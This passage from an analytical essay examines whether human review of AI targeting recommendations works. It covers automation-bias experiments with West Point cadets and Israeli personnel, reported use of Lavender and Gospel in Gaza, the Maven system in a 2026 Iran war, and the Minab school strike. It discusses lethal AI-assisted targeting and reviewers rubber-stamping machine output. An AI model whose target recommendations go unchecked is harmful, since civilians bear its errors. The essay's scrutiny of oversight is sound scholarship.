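In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the 2022 data who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They focused on the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's answer. They counted switching to the AI's wrong identification as automation bias.

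Cadets did this in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9 per cent) and civilians in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 per cent). A further analysis covered only the rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjusted for practice scores, AI background, attitudes to AI, age and sex. It put the rates at 8.3 per cent for cadets (margin of error 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 per cent for civilians (15.0 to 21.3). These rates are higher mainly because the AI was right in about half the rounds, when there was no wrong advice to follow, and leaving those rounds out roughly doubles both rates.

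On either measure, the cadets made fewer than half as many of these errors. Training is an obvious possible explanation, since all cadets learn about military technology and decision-making, and West Point teaches them to work with AI. But Kahn and colleagues did not train anyone in the experiment, and they write that they cannot prove that training made the difference. Defense One nevertheless treats this explanation as established in its headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026).

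The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. The adjustment for practice scores should remove some of this advantage, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill. The cadets were volunteers (236 of the 529 the course director emailed), and 72 per cent were men, compared with 43 per cent of the civilians. The civilians came from nine countries and took part three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI chatbots. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap matters little because the aircraft task does not depend on knowing about technology. A comparison with American students who took the test in 2025 would have been more convincing.

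Knowledge of AI does not obviously explain why the cadets resisted bad advice either. They scored far higher on the AI background index, but in an analysis of both groups together, neither that index nor practice scores nor attitudes to AI predicted who followed wrong advice. The analysis looked for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed a curve like the one from 2022.

The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when their adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it was not. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two. (The paper's summary tables give higher overall rates of switching, so the comparison is safer to use than the percentages.) Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of calibrated trust, and it would be a sensible habit with real equipment. In the experiment, however, the "tested" adviser was wrong as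 often as the other one, so the cadets were trusting a description, much as the Patriot crews had trusted what their trainers taught them about the system.

### What the 44 per cent counts

Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in 229 of the cadets' 516 rounds, or 44.4 per cent, and in 718 of the civilians' 1,592, or 45.1 per cent. They conclude that both groups rejected correct advice much more often than they accepted wrong advice. The cadets' figure probably includes many rounds in which the cadet and the computer agreed from the start, so it does not necessarily mean that cadets overruled a correct computer almost half the time.

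The problem is that the paper counts people as following the AI only if they switch to its answer. If a cadet correctly identifies an aircraft as friendly and the AI then gives the same answer, the cadet has no reason to switch, so the round counts as a rejection of correct advice. The paper does describe filtering for advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, which would exclude this round. Its appendix reproduces the questions and sample screens but gives no other coding rule.

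The totals suggest that the researchers did not apply that filter to the aversion figure. Each participant had five easier rounds, and the AI gave advice in four of the nine equally likely conditions. The expected number of AI-advised rounds is therefore:

- **Cadets:** 236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524, compared with the reported 516.
- **Civilians:** 702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560, compared with the reported 1,592.

The reported totals therefore match all the AI-advised rounds. If the researchers had kept only the rounds where the advice contradicted the first answer, the totals would have been about half as large, roughly 262 and 780. The participants' skill would not change this, because the advice was right or wrong at random and so contradicted about half of the correct first answers and half of the incorrect ones.

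If the AI was right in half of the cadets' rounds, it gave them correct advice about 258 times. Rejecting that advice 229 times would mean rejecting it 89 per cent of the time, which is hard to believe of people who mostly knew the answer. The table shows what may have happened instead, assuming that cadets' first answers were right as often as in practice.

| Cadet's first answer | AI right (about 258 rounds) | AI wrong (about 258 rounds) |
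|---|---|---|
| Right (77%) | 199 rounds: both agree, nothing to reject | 199 rounds: cadet switches to the wrong answer in 20 |
| Wrong (23%) | 59 rounds: cadet accepts the correction in 29 and refuses it in 30 | 59 rounds: both agree on the wrong answer |

On these assumptions, the cadet and the AI agreed in 199 of the 229 "rejections", and the cadet refused a correction in only 30, about 6 per cent of all AI-advised rounds.

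By this estimate, the cadets refused a correction in about half of the 59 rounds in which the AI could have corrected a mistake, so they may really have been reluctant to change their minds. The estimate depends on how many of their first answers, given under time pressure, were right. If only 60 per cent were, the cadets refused a correction in 74 of 103 rounds, or 72 per cent. Refusing correct advice could so be common, but the 44 per cent figure does not measure how common it is.

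The definition also helps explain why cadets and civilians had such similar scores. Half the advice was right, so any group that rarely changes its answers will score just under 50 per cent. Cadets also probably had fewer mistakes for the AI to correct, so the similarity does not establish the paper's conclusion that whatever protected them from automation bias did not make them more willing to accept good advice.

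The same counting also affects the automation-bias figures, but it weakens the conclusion less. In the reconstruction, the cadets received wrong advice after a correct first answer in 199 rounds and switched to the wrong answer in 20 of them, or about 10 per cent. If civilians' first answers were right 52 per cent of the time, as in their practice rounds, their rate would be about 35 per cent. That is probably too high, since it would mean that they followed wrong advice much more readily than right advice. If their first answers were right about 65 per cent of the time, they followed both kinds of advice about 28 per cent of the time. On either estimate, the cadets gave up correct answers less often than the civilians. Publishing separate counts for right and wrong first answers would show the actual rates.

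Cadets changed their answers about as often after AI advice (6.5 per cent of rounds) as after human advice (6.1 per cent), so even an accurate refusal rate would not show that they distrusted algorithms in particular. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from cadets' confidence in their own first answers.

### Approving a strike

In *Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky examined decisions closer to those in targeting than those in a survey about identifying aircraft, where mistakes have no victims, even imaginary ones. They built a replica of a decision-support system used for military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the University of Haifa's outline of the project, *The Use of Military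 AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, participants assess intelligence about a target that comes from either an AI or human analysts. The team wanted to know whether people would defer to the AI because it seemed objective, or prefer human assessments because they worried about the AI's limits and about who would answer for its errors.

Participants approved strikes more readily on information from intelligence officers than on information from the program, especially when many civilians might be harmed, according to Shereshevsky's summary of the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). The team found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky criticises legal scholars for often assuming that people will rubber-stamp an AI's targets, when experiments in other fields suggest that people are often reluctant to rely on machines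 if the stakes are high. He also warns that this is a single study with clear limitations. His summary gives the direction of the effects but not their size, so it doesn't show how much the difference would matter to a commander.

The study's great strength is its sample of military personnel from a country that had recently used such software in war. Participants also worked with a copy of the software instead of a written description. They became more reluctant to rely on it when a mistake would do more harm to civilians, which suggests that they did not simply dislike computers.

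But a preference for human advice is not necessarily algorithm aversion. To show that people were wrong to reject the program's advice, researchers need to know which strikes were right. The preference also doesn't rule out over-reliance. Suppose a program recommends 100 strikes, of which only 50 are lawful and worthwhile. Officers approve 80 if they think a human analyst recommended them, and 70 if they know a program did. They prefer the human's advice, yet they still approve at least 20 bad strikes on the program's advice.

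The study's abstract nevertheless reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion" (reproduced on Schneier's security blog in *AI for Military Support*, 2026). A safer reading is that participants held the program to a stricter standard than they held the intelligence officers to. Some extra caution was reasonable if the program was less reliable than the officers, or if nobody had told participants how reliable it was.

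The team also tested the effect of telling participants more about the basis for a recommendation. Shereshevsky reports that more detailed information "eliminated the gap" between human and AI advice. According to a reader's comment on Schneier's post, the second experiment showed three pieces of source data with each strike scenario. Such features led participants to evaluate the program's recommendations more thoughtfully, according to the abstract.

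This result is more encouraging than those of many civilian experiments, in which explanations often failed to improve decisions. Source data may be more useful than a general account of how an algorithm works, because an intelligence officer knows how to judge an intercepted call or a reported location. It also makes sense that people care less about who compiled the evidence once they can see some of it.

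Closing the gap between human and AI advice does not necessarily improve decisions, however. In the example above, extra detail might close it by persuading officers to approve 80 of the program's strikes instead of 70, but at least 30 bad strikes would then go ahead instead of 20. Alternatively, the detail might lead officers to reject more strikes from both sources. An army that wanted faster approvals and one that wanted fewer mistakes could both cite the same result, so it is important to know which strikes officers approved after seeing the detail, as well as how many.

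The detail also has to include evidence that could expose a mistake. Three more facts from the drone's filtered video might only have made the operator more confident that the lorry carrying water pipes was a rocket launcher. Participants in the Israeli experiment could weigh the data on the screen but could not call another unit to ask what was missing.

### What soldiers report and what they do

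Some researchers ask soldiers about trust directly. In a 2025 study cited by Kahn and colleagues, Paul Lushenko asked senior US military officers about AI for strategic decisions. He used a conjoint experiment, in which people judge descriptions of a system whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. A Brookings article describes a similar experiment that varied nine attributes to study service members' willingness to work with AI-enhanced military technology.

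This method can show which features officers care about because it separately varies features that tend to come together in real equipment. Officers might trust one drone more than another because it is more accurate, because it needs a person's approval before it attacks, or because it carries no weapon. If the more accurate drone is also the one that needs approval, researchers can't tell which feature matters to officers just by asking about those two drones.

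According to Kahn and colleagues, earlier work by Lushenko and Robert Sparrow found that some military respondents trust AI in theory but have a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI". This finding is useful for judging whether troops will accept a new system, but much less useful for predicting whether they will catch its errors.

In the West Point data, attitudes to AI as a whole did not predict who made the errors. Cadets scored 0.61 and civilians 0.59 on an index of trust in AI that ran from 0 to 1, yet the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. The groups did differ on some questions. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans, whereas many more civilians agreed than disagreed. Similarly, the airline pilots trusted a false fire warning even though they gave sensible answers in a questionnaire.

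The Australian Army Research Centre has published work on a decision soldiers might make in combat about whether to shoot, with or without help from vision AI. This software detects and tracks objects on a screen and labels them, for example as a vehicle or a person. It can classify an object only if its digital library contains something similar.

The Australian Army Research Centre sets out competing expectations in an article on whether such tools improve ethical choices on the battlefield. Accurate labels might prevent mistakes, because soldiers have little information and even less time. Pessimists worry that soldiers will take less care if they can blame the machine, or that they will lose the habit of moral judgment through lack of practice. Researchers have to test these claims by watching what people do, because a soldier may sincerely believe they would never blame the software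 for a bad shot and then do so.

In the aircraft experiments, Kahn and colleagues tested whether people followed wrong advice, but not whether they missed something because the machine had not pointed it out. Students in the NASA experiment often missed events that their computer aid did not announce. A soldier using vision AI could similarly look at three labelled vehicles and overlook an unlabelled person beside them. The low error rate among cadets does not show that such mistakes would be rare.

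### Why the results differ

The experiments with the aircraft task and the replica targeting system involved different decisions and measured different things. They can seem to contradict each other, partly because writers describe them all as tests of "trust" or "bias".

| Experiment | Participants | Decision | What researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | About 9,000 adults in nine countries | Is the aircraft friendly or hostile? | Any change of answer after advice | Changes after AI advice peaked among people with some AI background |
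| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 civilians | Is the aircraft friendly or hostile? | Changes to the AI's wrong answer | Cadets made these changes less than half as often |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Should the strike go ahead? | Approvals on AI and human advice | People preferred human advice until they saw more detail |

The difference is probably partly due to the stakes. Cadets treated human and AI advice much alike when identifying an aircraft, while the Israelis preferred human advice when deciding whether to kill. The Israelis' preference also grew with the expected harm to civilians, which is better evidence that stakes matter than a comparison between two groups from different countries.

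When people see the advice also matters. In the aircraft task, participants had to give their own answer before they saw any advice, and the screen then reminded them of that answer. People may stick to an answer they have already given, and they have at least looked at the picture. A system like Lavender gives its recommendation first, so the reviewer may never form an independent view. The cadets' low rate of automation bias may therefore partly reflect the procedure, and they might follow more wrong advice if they saw it first.

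The advice in the aircraft task was also unusually bad. It was right half the time on a question with two possible answers, which is no better than guessing. Participants did not know this, and a tool that inaccurate would not stay in service long. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when a system was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Cadets who reject advice this poor might still accept a rare mistake from a program that is usually right.

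Participants also had little chance to learn from experience. In the aircraft task, they received feedback in the practice rounds, before they started receiving advice. A real operator may discover that a program often confuses two types of vehicle and start checking for that error. But feedback in war can also mislead. If analysts assume that everyone killed in a strike was a fighter, the operator will hear that the program was right even when it was wrong, and will trust it more.

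Time pressure also differed. Participants in the aircraft task had seven or ten seconds to look at a picture. An officer in a headquarters may have enough time to check one recommendation properly but not the forty queued behind it. The officer may also be rushed by a commander waiting for an answer or a chance to strike that is about to pass.

### Twelve minutes and many weeks

None of these experiments tested how reviewing thousands of recommendations affects a person's judgment. The median cadet finished the survey in 12 minutes. An average participant received AI advice in only four or five rounds, and the advice was wrong in about two of them. By contrast, unnamed Israeli intelligence officers described reviewing a long list of people in Gaza for seconds each, though Kahn and colleagues consider this account, reported by Fortune (2024), probably inaccurate.

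Researchers use short sessions with frequent errors because rare errors would take too many rounds to study. The cadets faced wrong AI advice in roughly 258 rounds. If the program had been wrong only once in 100 rounds, the researchers would have needed about 25,800 AI-advised rounds to observe the same number of errors, 50 times as many as they had. They could recruit thousands more cadets for a few minutes each, but then nobody would see the program work well for long enough to get used to it. To study how people get used to a reliable program, they would have to keep the same people at the task for days or weeks.

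The outcome of a longer experiment is hard to predict. Tired reviewers might start accepting everything, while others might find a serious mistake on the second day and distrust the program from then on. The older laboratory work gives more reason to expect complacency, because people who had other tasks stopped watching a consistently reliable system within a single session. But those people were not deciding whether to kill anyone, and the Israeli results suggest that this matters.

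The number of targets a system proposes can also matter more than officers' attitude toward it. Shereshevsky contrasts a human-led process that identifies 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. Suppose officers approve 90 per cent of the human analysts' targets but, being wary of the AI system, only 60 per cent of its targets. They would approve 90 strikes a year on the analysts' advice and the same number every three days on the system's. A researcher whose experiment compared only the approval rates would conclude that these officers are averse to algorithms.

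Participants also knew that researchers were studying their decisions, so they may have been more careful than usual or given the answers they thought a responsible officer should give. One reader of Schneier's blog raised this possibility after seeing that the Israeli results conflicted with press reports of rapid approvals. Another reader said the paper also found that participants who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. If so, results from a calm setting may not hold after an attack that has killed the reviewers' friends.

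Finally, these experiments tested individuals, but armed forces make such decisions through a chain of command. Kahn and colleagues note that standing procedures could instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The fault would then lie with the senior officers who wrote the procedures, and an individual's scepticism might make little difference. Kahn and colleagues suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory. The team would need a commander who sets a quota or complains about delays, because a cadet who can reject wrong advice when working alone may find it harder when a superior wants the target approved.

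## What happened to human review in Gaza and Iran?

Israeli and American staff have reviewed computer-generated targets for weeks on end in real wars, conditions that no experiment has reproduced. Outsiders know about those reviews mainly from anonymous officers, official statements and leaks from unpublished inquiries. In Gaza, some Israeli officers said they barely checked the people a program had marked, while the military says its staff make the decisions. In Iran, a US strike apparently hit a school that American records still listed as a military site. The evidence so far suggests that the mistake came from an outdated record that people had several chances to correct, but AI's role is still unclear.

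### What Gospel and Lavender give an officer

Press investigations describe three Israeli programs that helped find targets in Gaza. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures as targets, dozens in a single day according to Common Dreams. A former intelligence officer quoted by The Conversation called it "a mass assassination factory". Lavender, which proposes people, gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from one to 100 based on how many characteristics they matched, and those with high scores became potential targets, Fortune reports. The third program, Where's Daddy?, tracked the people Lavender had marked and alerted the military when they went home, often to their families. Together, the programs could give an officer a person to attack, a place and a time, and the officer then had to decide whether to authorise the bombing.

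The main account of how officers made that decision is *‘Lavender’*, an investigation that +972 Magazine and another Israeli outlet, Local Call, published in April 2024. According to Progressive Hub, which republished part of it, its sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with the technology during the war. They said that in the first weeks the army relied almost completely on the Lavender system, which marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.

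The army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, according to an excerpt in Longreads (2024). It did not require them to check thoroughly why the program had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One officer said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp". This officer normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the target was male.

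Nover notes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the Israeli military did not deny that Lavender exists. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the military confirmed that its intelligence officers use AI but said that the output is only advisory and that people make the key decisions. The military describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, which sounds very different from the officers' account, although a database can also contain scores. The more important disagreement is over how officers used the output, because a recommendation can be advisory under the rules even if the person who receives it almost never rejects it.

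Some later work casts doubt on the officers' account. Kahn and colleagues, who ran the West Point experiment, think the reports of reviews lasting seconds are probably inaccurate. In an experiment by Shereshevsky's team, Israeli personnel were warier of a program's advice than of an intelligence officer's. But the participants did not have thousands of names to review, so the result does not refute the testimony. Shereshevsky wrote in 2026 that nobody yet knows whether people defer to such systems in practice.

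The accounts of six officers with direct experience are good evidence that hasty reviews took place, but much weaker evidence of how common they were, because the officers chose to speak to journalists and may not be typical. Fortune could not verify their claims, and the 20-second figure is one officer's estimate. The military could settle much of the dispute by publishing how many of Lavender's names its officers rejected and how long they spent on each name.

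### Two hundred hours of checking

If one officer had spent 20 seconds on each of the 37,000 people, the whole list would have taken about 206 hours. Twenty officers could have finished it in a little over ten hours.

A more careful review was possible. At ten minutes per person on the list, the same twenty officers would have needed about 6,170 hours in total, or 26 days of twelve-hour shifts. Ten minutes may still be too little to decide whether to kill someone, but the calculation suggests that the length of the list alone did not make reviews of only a few seconds necessary. Commanders could have assigned more reviewers, waited longer or attacked fewer people.

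The officers also said that Israeli intelligence knew Lavender was only 90 per cent accurate in identifying militants. If this means that one in ten of the 37,000 people on the list was there by mistake, the army had wrongly marked 3,700. The figure would make little sense as an error rate for everyone Lavender scored, because a tenth of Gaza's roughly two million people is far more than the number on the list.

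Not all 3,700 would have died, since marking someone did not guarantee an attack. But the figure leaves out relatives and neighbours killed alongside people whom Lavender had identified correctly. An army could therefore halve the program's error rate and still kill more civilians if it attacked more people in their homes.

Checking that a target is male would catch very few of these mistakes. Fortune reports that the data behind Lavender included some Palestinian civil defence workers, who do rescue work. If the program learned to associate their habits with membership of Hamas, it could mark a male rescue worker, and he would pass the check. An officer could only have recognised the mistake by examining the intelligence the program had used to mark him, which the army reportedly did not require.

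### How Maven changed the pace in Iran

The US military's Maven Smart System is better documented, partly because the Pentagon and its contractor, Palantir, demonstrate it publicly. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how Maven combines satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and other data on one map. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources. Computer-vision programs search the images and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. Analysts are responsible for checking these labels.

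A user can then select a target and compare the distance, fuel and time to strike of the aircraft or missiles available to attack it. The software can rank these options. The user orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result. Maven does much of the sensing and analysis and suggests how to attack, while a person makes the choice.

Maven also uses large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text, which let analysts ask questions in ordinary language and look for patterns across thousands of detections. In the Iran war, the model was Anthropic's Claude. Accounts of its role vary. The Decoder says Claude, within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas CSIS says the computer-vision programs find objects in images.

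Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon drop a contract term that restricted Claude's use in fully autonomous lethal weapons. That restriction has little bearing on Maven as CSIS describes it, because a person orders each strike.

American officials have stressed the role of the person who approves a strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets but that humans approved the strikes, according to Particle News. President Donald Trump told *Time* magazine that he would not allow AI to make lethal decisions, Good Morning America reports. Neither statement indicates how much the person who approved a strike knew about the target or how long they had to examine it.

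The US military struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times as many as it could have managed before Maven, according to CSIS. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer told Congress in May that Maven and a related data platform had enabled US forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets" within weeks (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*).

Stanley's figures for speed are harder to interpret. Stanley says in one passage that the two systems cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and in another that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region fell "from weeks to hours". These figures may refer to different tasks, such as finding a weapon for one target and coordinating a whole day's strikes, but the statement defines neither. It also does not give the time people spent checking that a target was what the software or the records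 indicated.

Faster targeting can leave analysts more time to check each target. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and only 3 per cent analysing it. An analyst who handled one target in a ten-hour shift would therefore have 18 minutes to analyse it. If software cut the collecting to half the shift, the analyst could use the other five hours to analyse ten targets for 30 minutes each.

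The Army's exercises suggest that it used much of the time it saved to employ fewer people. In 2023 and 2024, according to an assessment quoted by CSIS, about 20 people using Maven performed as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. If those 2,000 had spent 3 per cent of their time on analysis, they would have done as much of it as 60 people working full time, which is more than 20 people could do even if they did nothing else. Cukor's percentages were a rough description of the period and may not fit this cell, and software now does some of the analysis. Still, the comparison makes it doubtful that the time saved went mainly to human judgment.

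CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Its evidence covers speed, staffing and what the software can do. Supporting the claim would also require data on how many wrong targets people approved with and without Maven.

Just Security asks how much scrutiny staff could realistically have given 1,000 targets before the first day's strikes. That depends partly on when they checked them. Planners usually prepare the opening strikes of a war in advance, so staff may have had months to check some targets. But an early check protects civilians only if the facts about the target stay the same or somebody checks again.

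### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Many of the dead were children. A UN mission counted 157 dead and found grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Air Force Times gives the death toll as 168.

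The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside it. Satellite images show that the school was walled off from the base between 2013 and 2016. Just Security describes the bright paint and playgrounds that were also added, and by 2026 the school had a website and used social media. The US Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled it a military target.

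The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary US inquiry had attributed the strike to outdated data, but that people briefed on the inquiry did not know why staff had used the data or who had failed to verify it. According to Futurism's summary of the newspaper's reporting, officers at Central Command had used the agency's data to create the strike coordinates.

Later reports, which rely largely on unnamed sources, describe several missed chances to find the mistake. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder, an analyst had noticed the changes at the site and flagged them in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the one used for targeting. In July, three sources told CNN that officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab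 school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that these warnings were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets.

The two accounts can both be true. The 2019 note was about this building, and the people planning the strike apparently never saw it. The alerts, as CNN's sources described them, warned that intelligence was old but did not necessarily reveal that the building was a school. Connecting the databases would have let the planners see the note. Fixing the problem with the alerts would have required commanders to forbid staff to use a target until someone had dealt with the warning.

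AI's contribution is less clear. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether staff had used Maven to identify the school as a target. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that its sources blamed people. Semafor also pointed out that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite images with old ones. Those reviewers were in much the same position as the drone operator looking at the lorry full of water pipes.

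In September, Bloomberg published an investigation that attributed a larger role to AI. It cited officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review, who listed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises these findings, though its headline mentions only AI. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site.

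"Recommended" could mean that a computer-vision program examined the building and wrongly classified it as military, or that Maven proposed attacking a target that the Defense Intelligence Agency had already listed. In the second case, a planner working from a paper list would have received the same wrong information. AI could still have contributed to a failure of review by letting staff process so many targets that they had no time to recheck old ones.

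The sources may also be biased, since officials who want to expand Maven have a reason to blame its users, and the users have a reason to blame Maven. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That is probably right, but it leaves open how much the software influenced the decision.

The Pentagon's report might resolve some of this. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), it had been almost finished for months when Bloomberg reported in mid-October that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to withhold it until after the 3 November elections. For now, the outdated record is the best-supported cause. The claims about ignored warnings and overreliance on AI are plausible but come from people outsiders cannot question.

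### A hearing on human approval

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing titled *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The hearing notice listed the erosion of meaningful human control among its concerns. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

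The five witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None represented the Pentagon, so the hearing was more useful for arguments about review than for evidence of how staff had reviewed targets in Iran.

Two of the witnesses' organisations had already set out their concerns. *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch's June briefing for UN talks, described how armed forces use AI to help decide whom to attack, what force to use, and how to weigh the expected harm to civilians. If software influences all of these choices, a person who makes only the last one has less to decide than it seems. Steven Feldstein, the witness from Carnegie, had argued in *The Unintended Consequences of Iran's Asymmetric Strategy and America's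 AI War* (2026) that the scale of AI-enabled warfare in Iran would test the limits of protecting civilians.

Three months before the hearing, more than 200 human rights groups and advocates called in a joint statement for an immediate halt to the use of AI in "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. CounterVortex's *Rights groups call to end AI in warfare* reports their view that a human in the loop cannot prevent the lethal consequences of faster targeting.

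This claim is much stronger than the witnesses' warning. If a person approved the Minab strike, it supports the warning, because approval did not prevent it. But the strike does not show that human review could never have worked, since someone with a current satellite image or the 2019 note might well have stopped it. A ban on AI would also have left the wrong entry in the agency's database, although planners without AI might have attacked fewer places and had more time to check each one.

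A House bill would extend the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons to software that helps select targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

### Many reviewers and no overall judgment

Even if every reviewer is careful, dividing the work can leave nobody responsible for judging the whole attack. At Minab, one part of the government maintained the label on the building, an analyst noticed that the site had changed, Central Command officers produced the coordinates, and others approved and launched the missiles. Any of them could reasonably have assumed that somebody else had checked whether the building was still military.

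Armies divided up this work long before AI, but software can make the problem worse by presenting many people's work as a single item on a map. A target with coordinates, a category and a suitable weapon looks finished. The officer who sees it may not know that one of those details is ten years old, or that three apparent confirmations all come from the same database. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* urges governments to study both the technology and how it affects what commanders see and how quickly they act.

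Perhaps nobody judges the campaign as a whole either. The rule on proportionality applies to each attack separately. Suppose officers approve 1,000 strikes, each expected to kill three civilians, and are right each time that three deaths are not excessive for the target. The campaign will kill about 3,000 civilians, yet no officer has had to decide whether its aims justify 3,000 deaths. When an army could manage only a few strikes a day, a commander might have followed all of them and noticed the total rising. At 1,000 a day, a commander can't do that unless someone keeps count.

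Maven could presumably keep a running total of expected civilian deaths, flag targets with old data and record who checked what. Stanley describes it as a shared view for more than 50,000 users, from deployed operators to the president. With those functions, it would give senior commanders a better overview than they had when the information was on eight or nine separate systems. But someone would need to be responsible for watching the total and have the authority to slow the campaign down.

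### When targets are no longer scarce

Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that software could weaken restraint in war even if it made no mistakes. The law of war permits an army to attack lawful targets but does not require it to. Armies have often left such targets alone for moral or practical reasons, or because they could not find and attack them all. Because armies could do less than the law allowed, they have spared people and buildings that the law did not protect.

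Target-generating software gives an air force more targets to choose from. An air force with 100 targets for the year has to consider which matter most, but if it has thousands and enough bombs, it can attack minor ones too. The campaign may then destroy far more than it would have when targets were scarce, even if each strike is lawful.

Careful human review does not solve this problem, because if the reviewer's task is to reject unlawful targets and the software proposes only lawful ones, a perfect reviewer will approve them all. To restore restraint, someone also has to ask whether a lawful attack is worth making.

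An Israeli officer had presented the removal of this limit as an advantage. Yuval Abraham (2024), who wrote the +972 investigation, reports that the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, published a 2021 book on human-machine teams under the pen name "Brigadier General Y.S." In it, the officer complained of a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets, which he saw as delaying attacks on the enemy. Shereshevsky and Shany argue that the same delay could be a source of restraint.

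One possible remedy is to tighten the rule on proportionality for strikes that rely on such software. The law could presume that a strike is illegal if it would harm more than a fixed number of civilians, or allow such harm only when the target is especially valuable. Shereshevsky acknowledges that lawyers would have to agree on what makes a target valuable, and that a defender might hide more fighters among civilians to exploit the limit.

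Shereshevsky himself says the restraint argument is theoretical. Finding more targets leads to more strikes only if the army also has the aircraft, the weapons and the political will. He leaves open whether armies in bitter urban wars would destroy much less without the software, or would attack as widely as their staff could manage.

### Software or commanders' choices?

The +972 investigation that made Lavender famous provides some of the strongest evidence against blaming the software. Its sources said the army approved the use of the lists, did not require officers to examine the intelligence and adopted what the magazine calls "a permissive policy for casualties". One source, quoted by Common Dreams, said it was "much easier to bomb a family's home". None of this follows from Lavender's scores. Commanders could have used the same program to decide whom to investigate, demanded separate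 evidence before each attack and avoided striking homes.

Commanders' choices also seem to have mattered at Minab. If CNN's sources are right, the targeting platform flagged the intelligence as old to officials, who proceeded anyway to save time. Hegseth had drastically scaled back the Pentagon office that Congress created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, according to Michigan Public (2026). A fully staffed office might not have found the school, but looking for such mistakes was part of its purpose.

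The counterargument is convincing about responsibility, because commanders chose the rules and the law holds people accountable for attacks, but less so about the scale of the harm. Suppose an army uses the same careless 20-second review in two wars, and one target in ten is wrong. In the first war, analysts find 100 people by hand and wrongly mark ten. In the second, a program finds 37,000 and wrongly marks 3,700. The same review does 370 times as much harm in the second war because the program finds so many more targets.

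The software can also influence which rules commanders choose. An army that finds 100 people a year to target has little reason to skip checks, since its staff can keep up. Once a program has produced 37,000 names, each careful check seems to delay the campaign, and a commander may feel pressure to stop checking. That pressure does not excuse skipping the checks, but an army that buys such a program should expect it and decide in advance how many targets its staff can properly review.

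The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reports that Central Command has since tightened its targeting process and now makes more use of AI to verify intelligence. This could help if the new tools draw on independent sources. A program that searched the web for every building on the target list might have found the school's website within seconds, but one that checked the same outdated database would have confirmed the error. Someone would also need to act on a correct alert, and officials reportedly ignored the alerts they had before the Minab strike.

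## Which designs and training keep human judgment effective?

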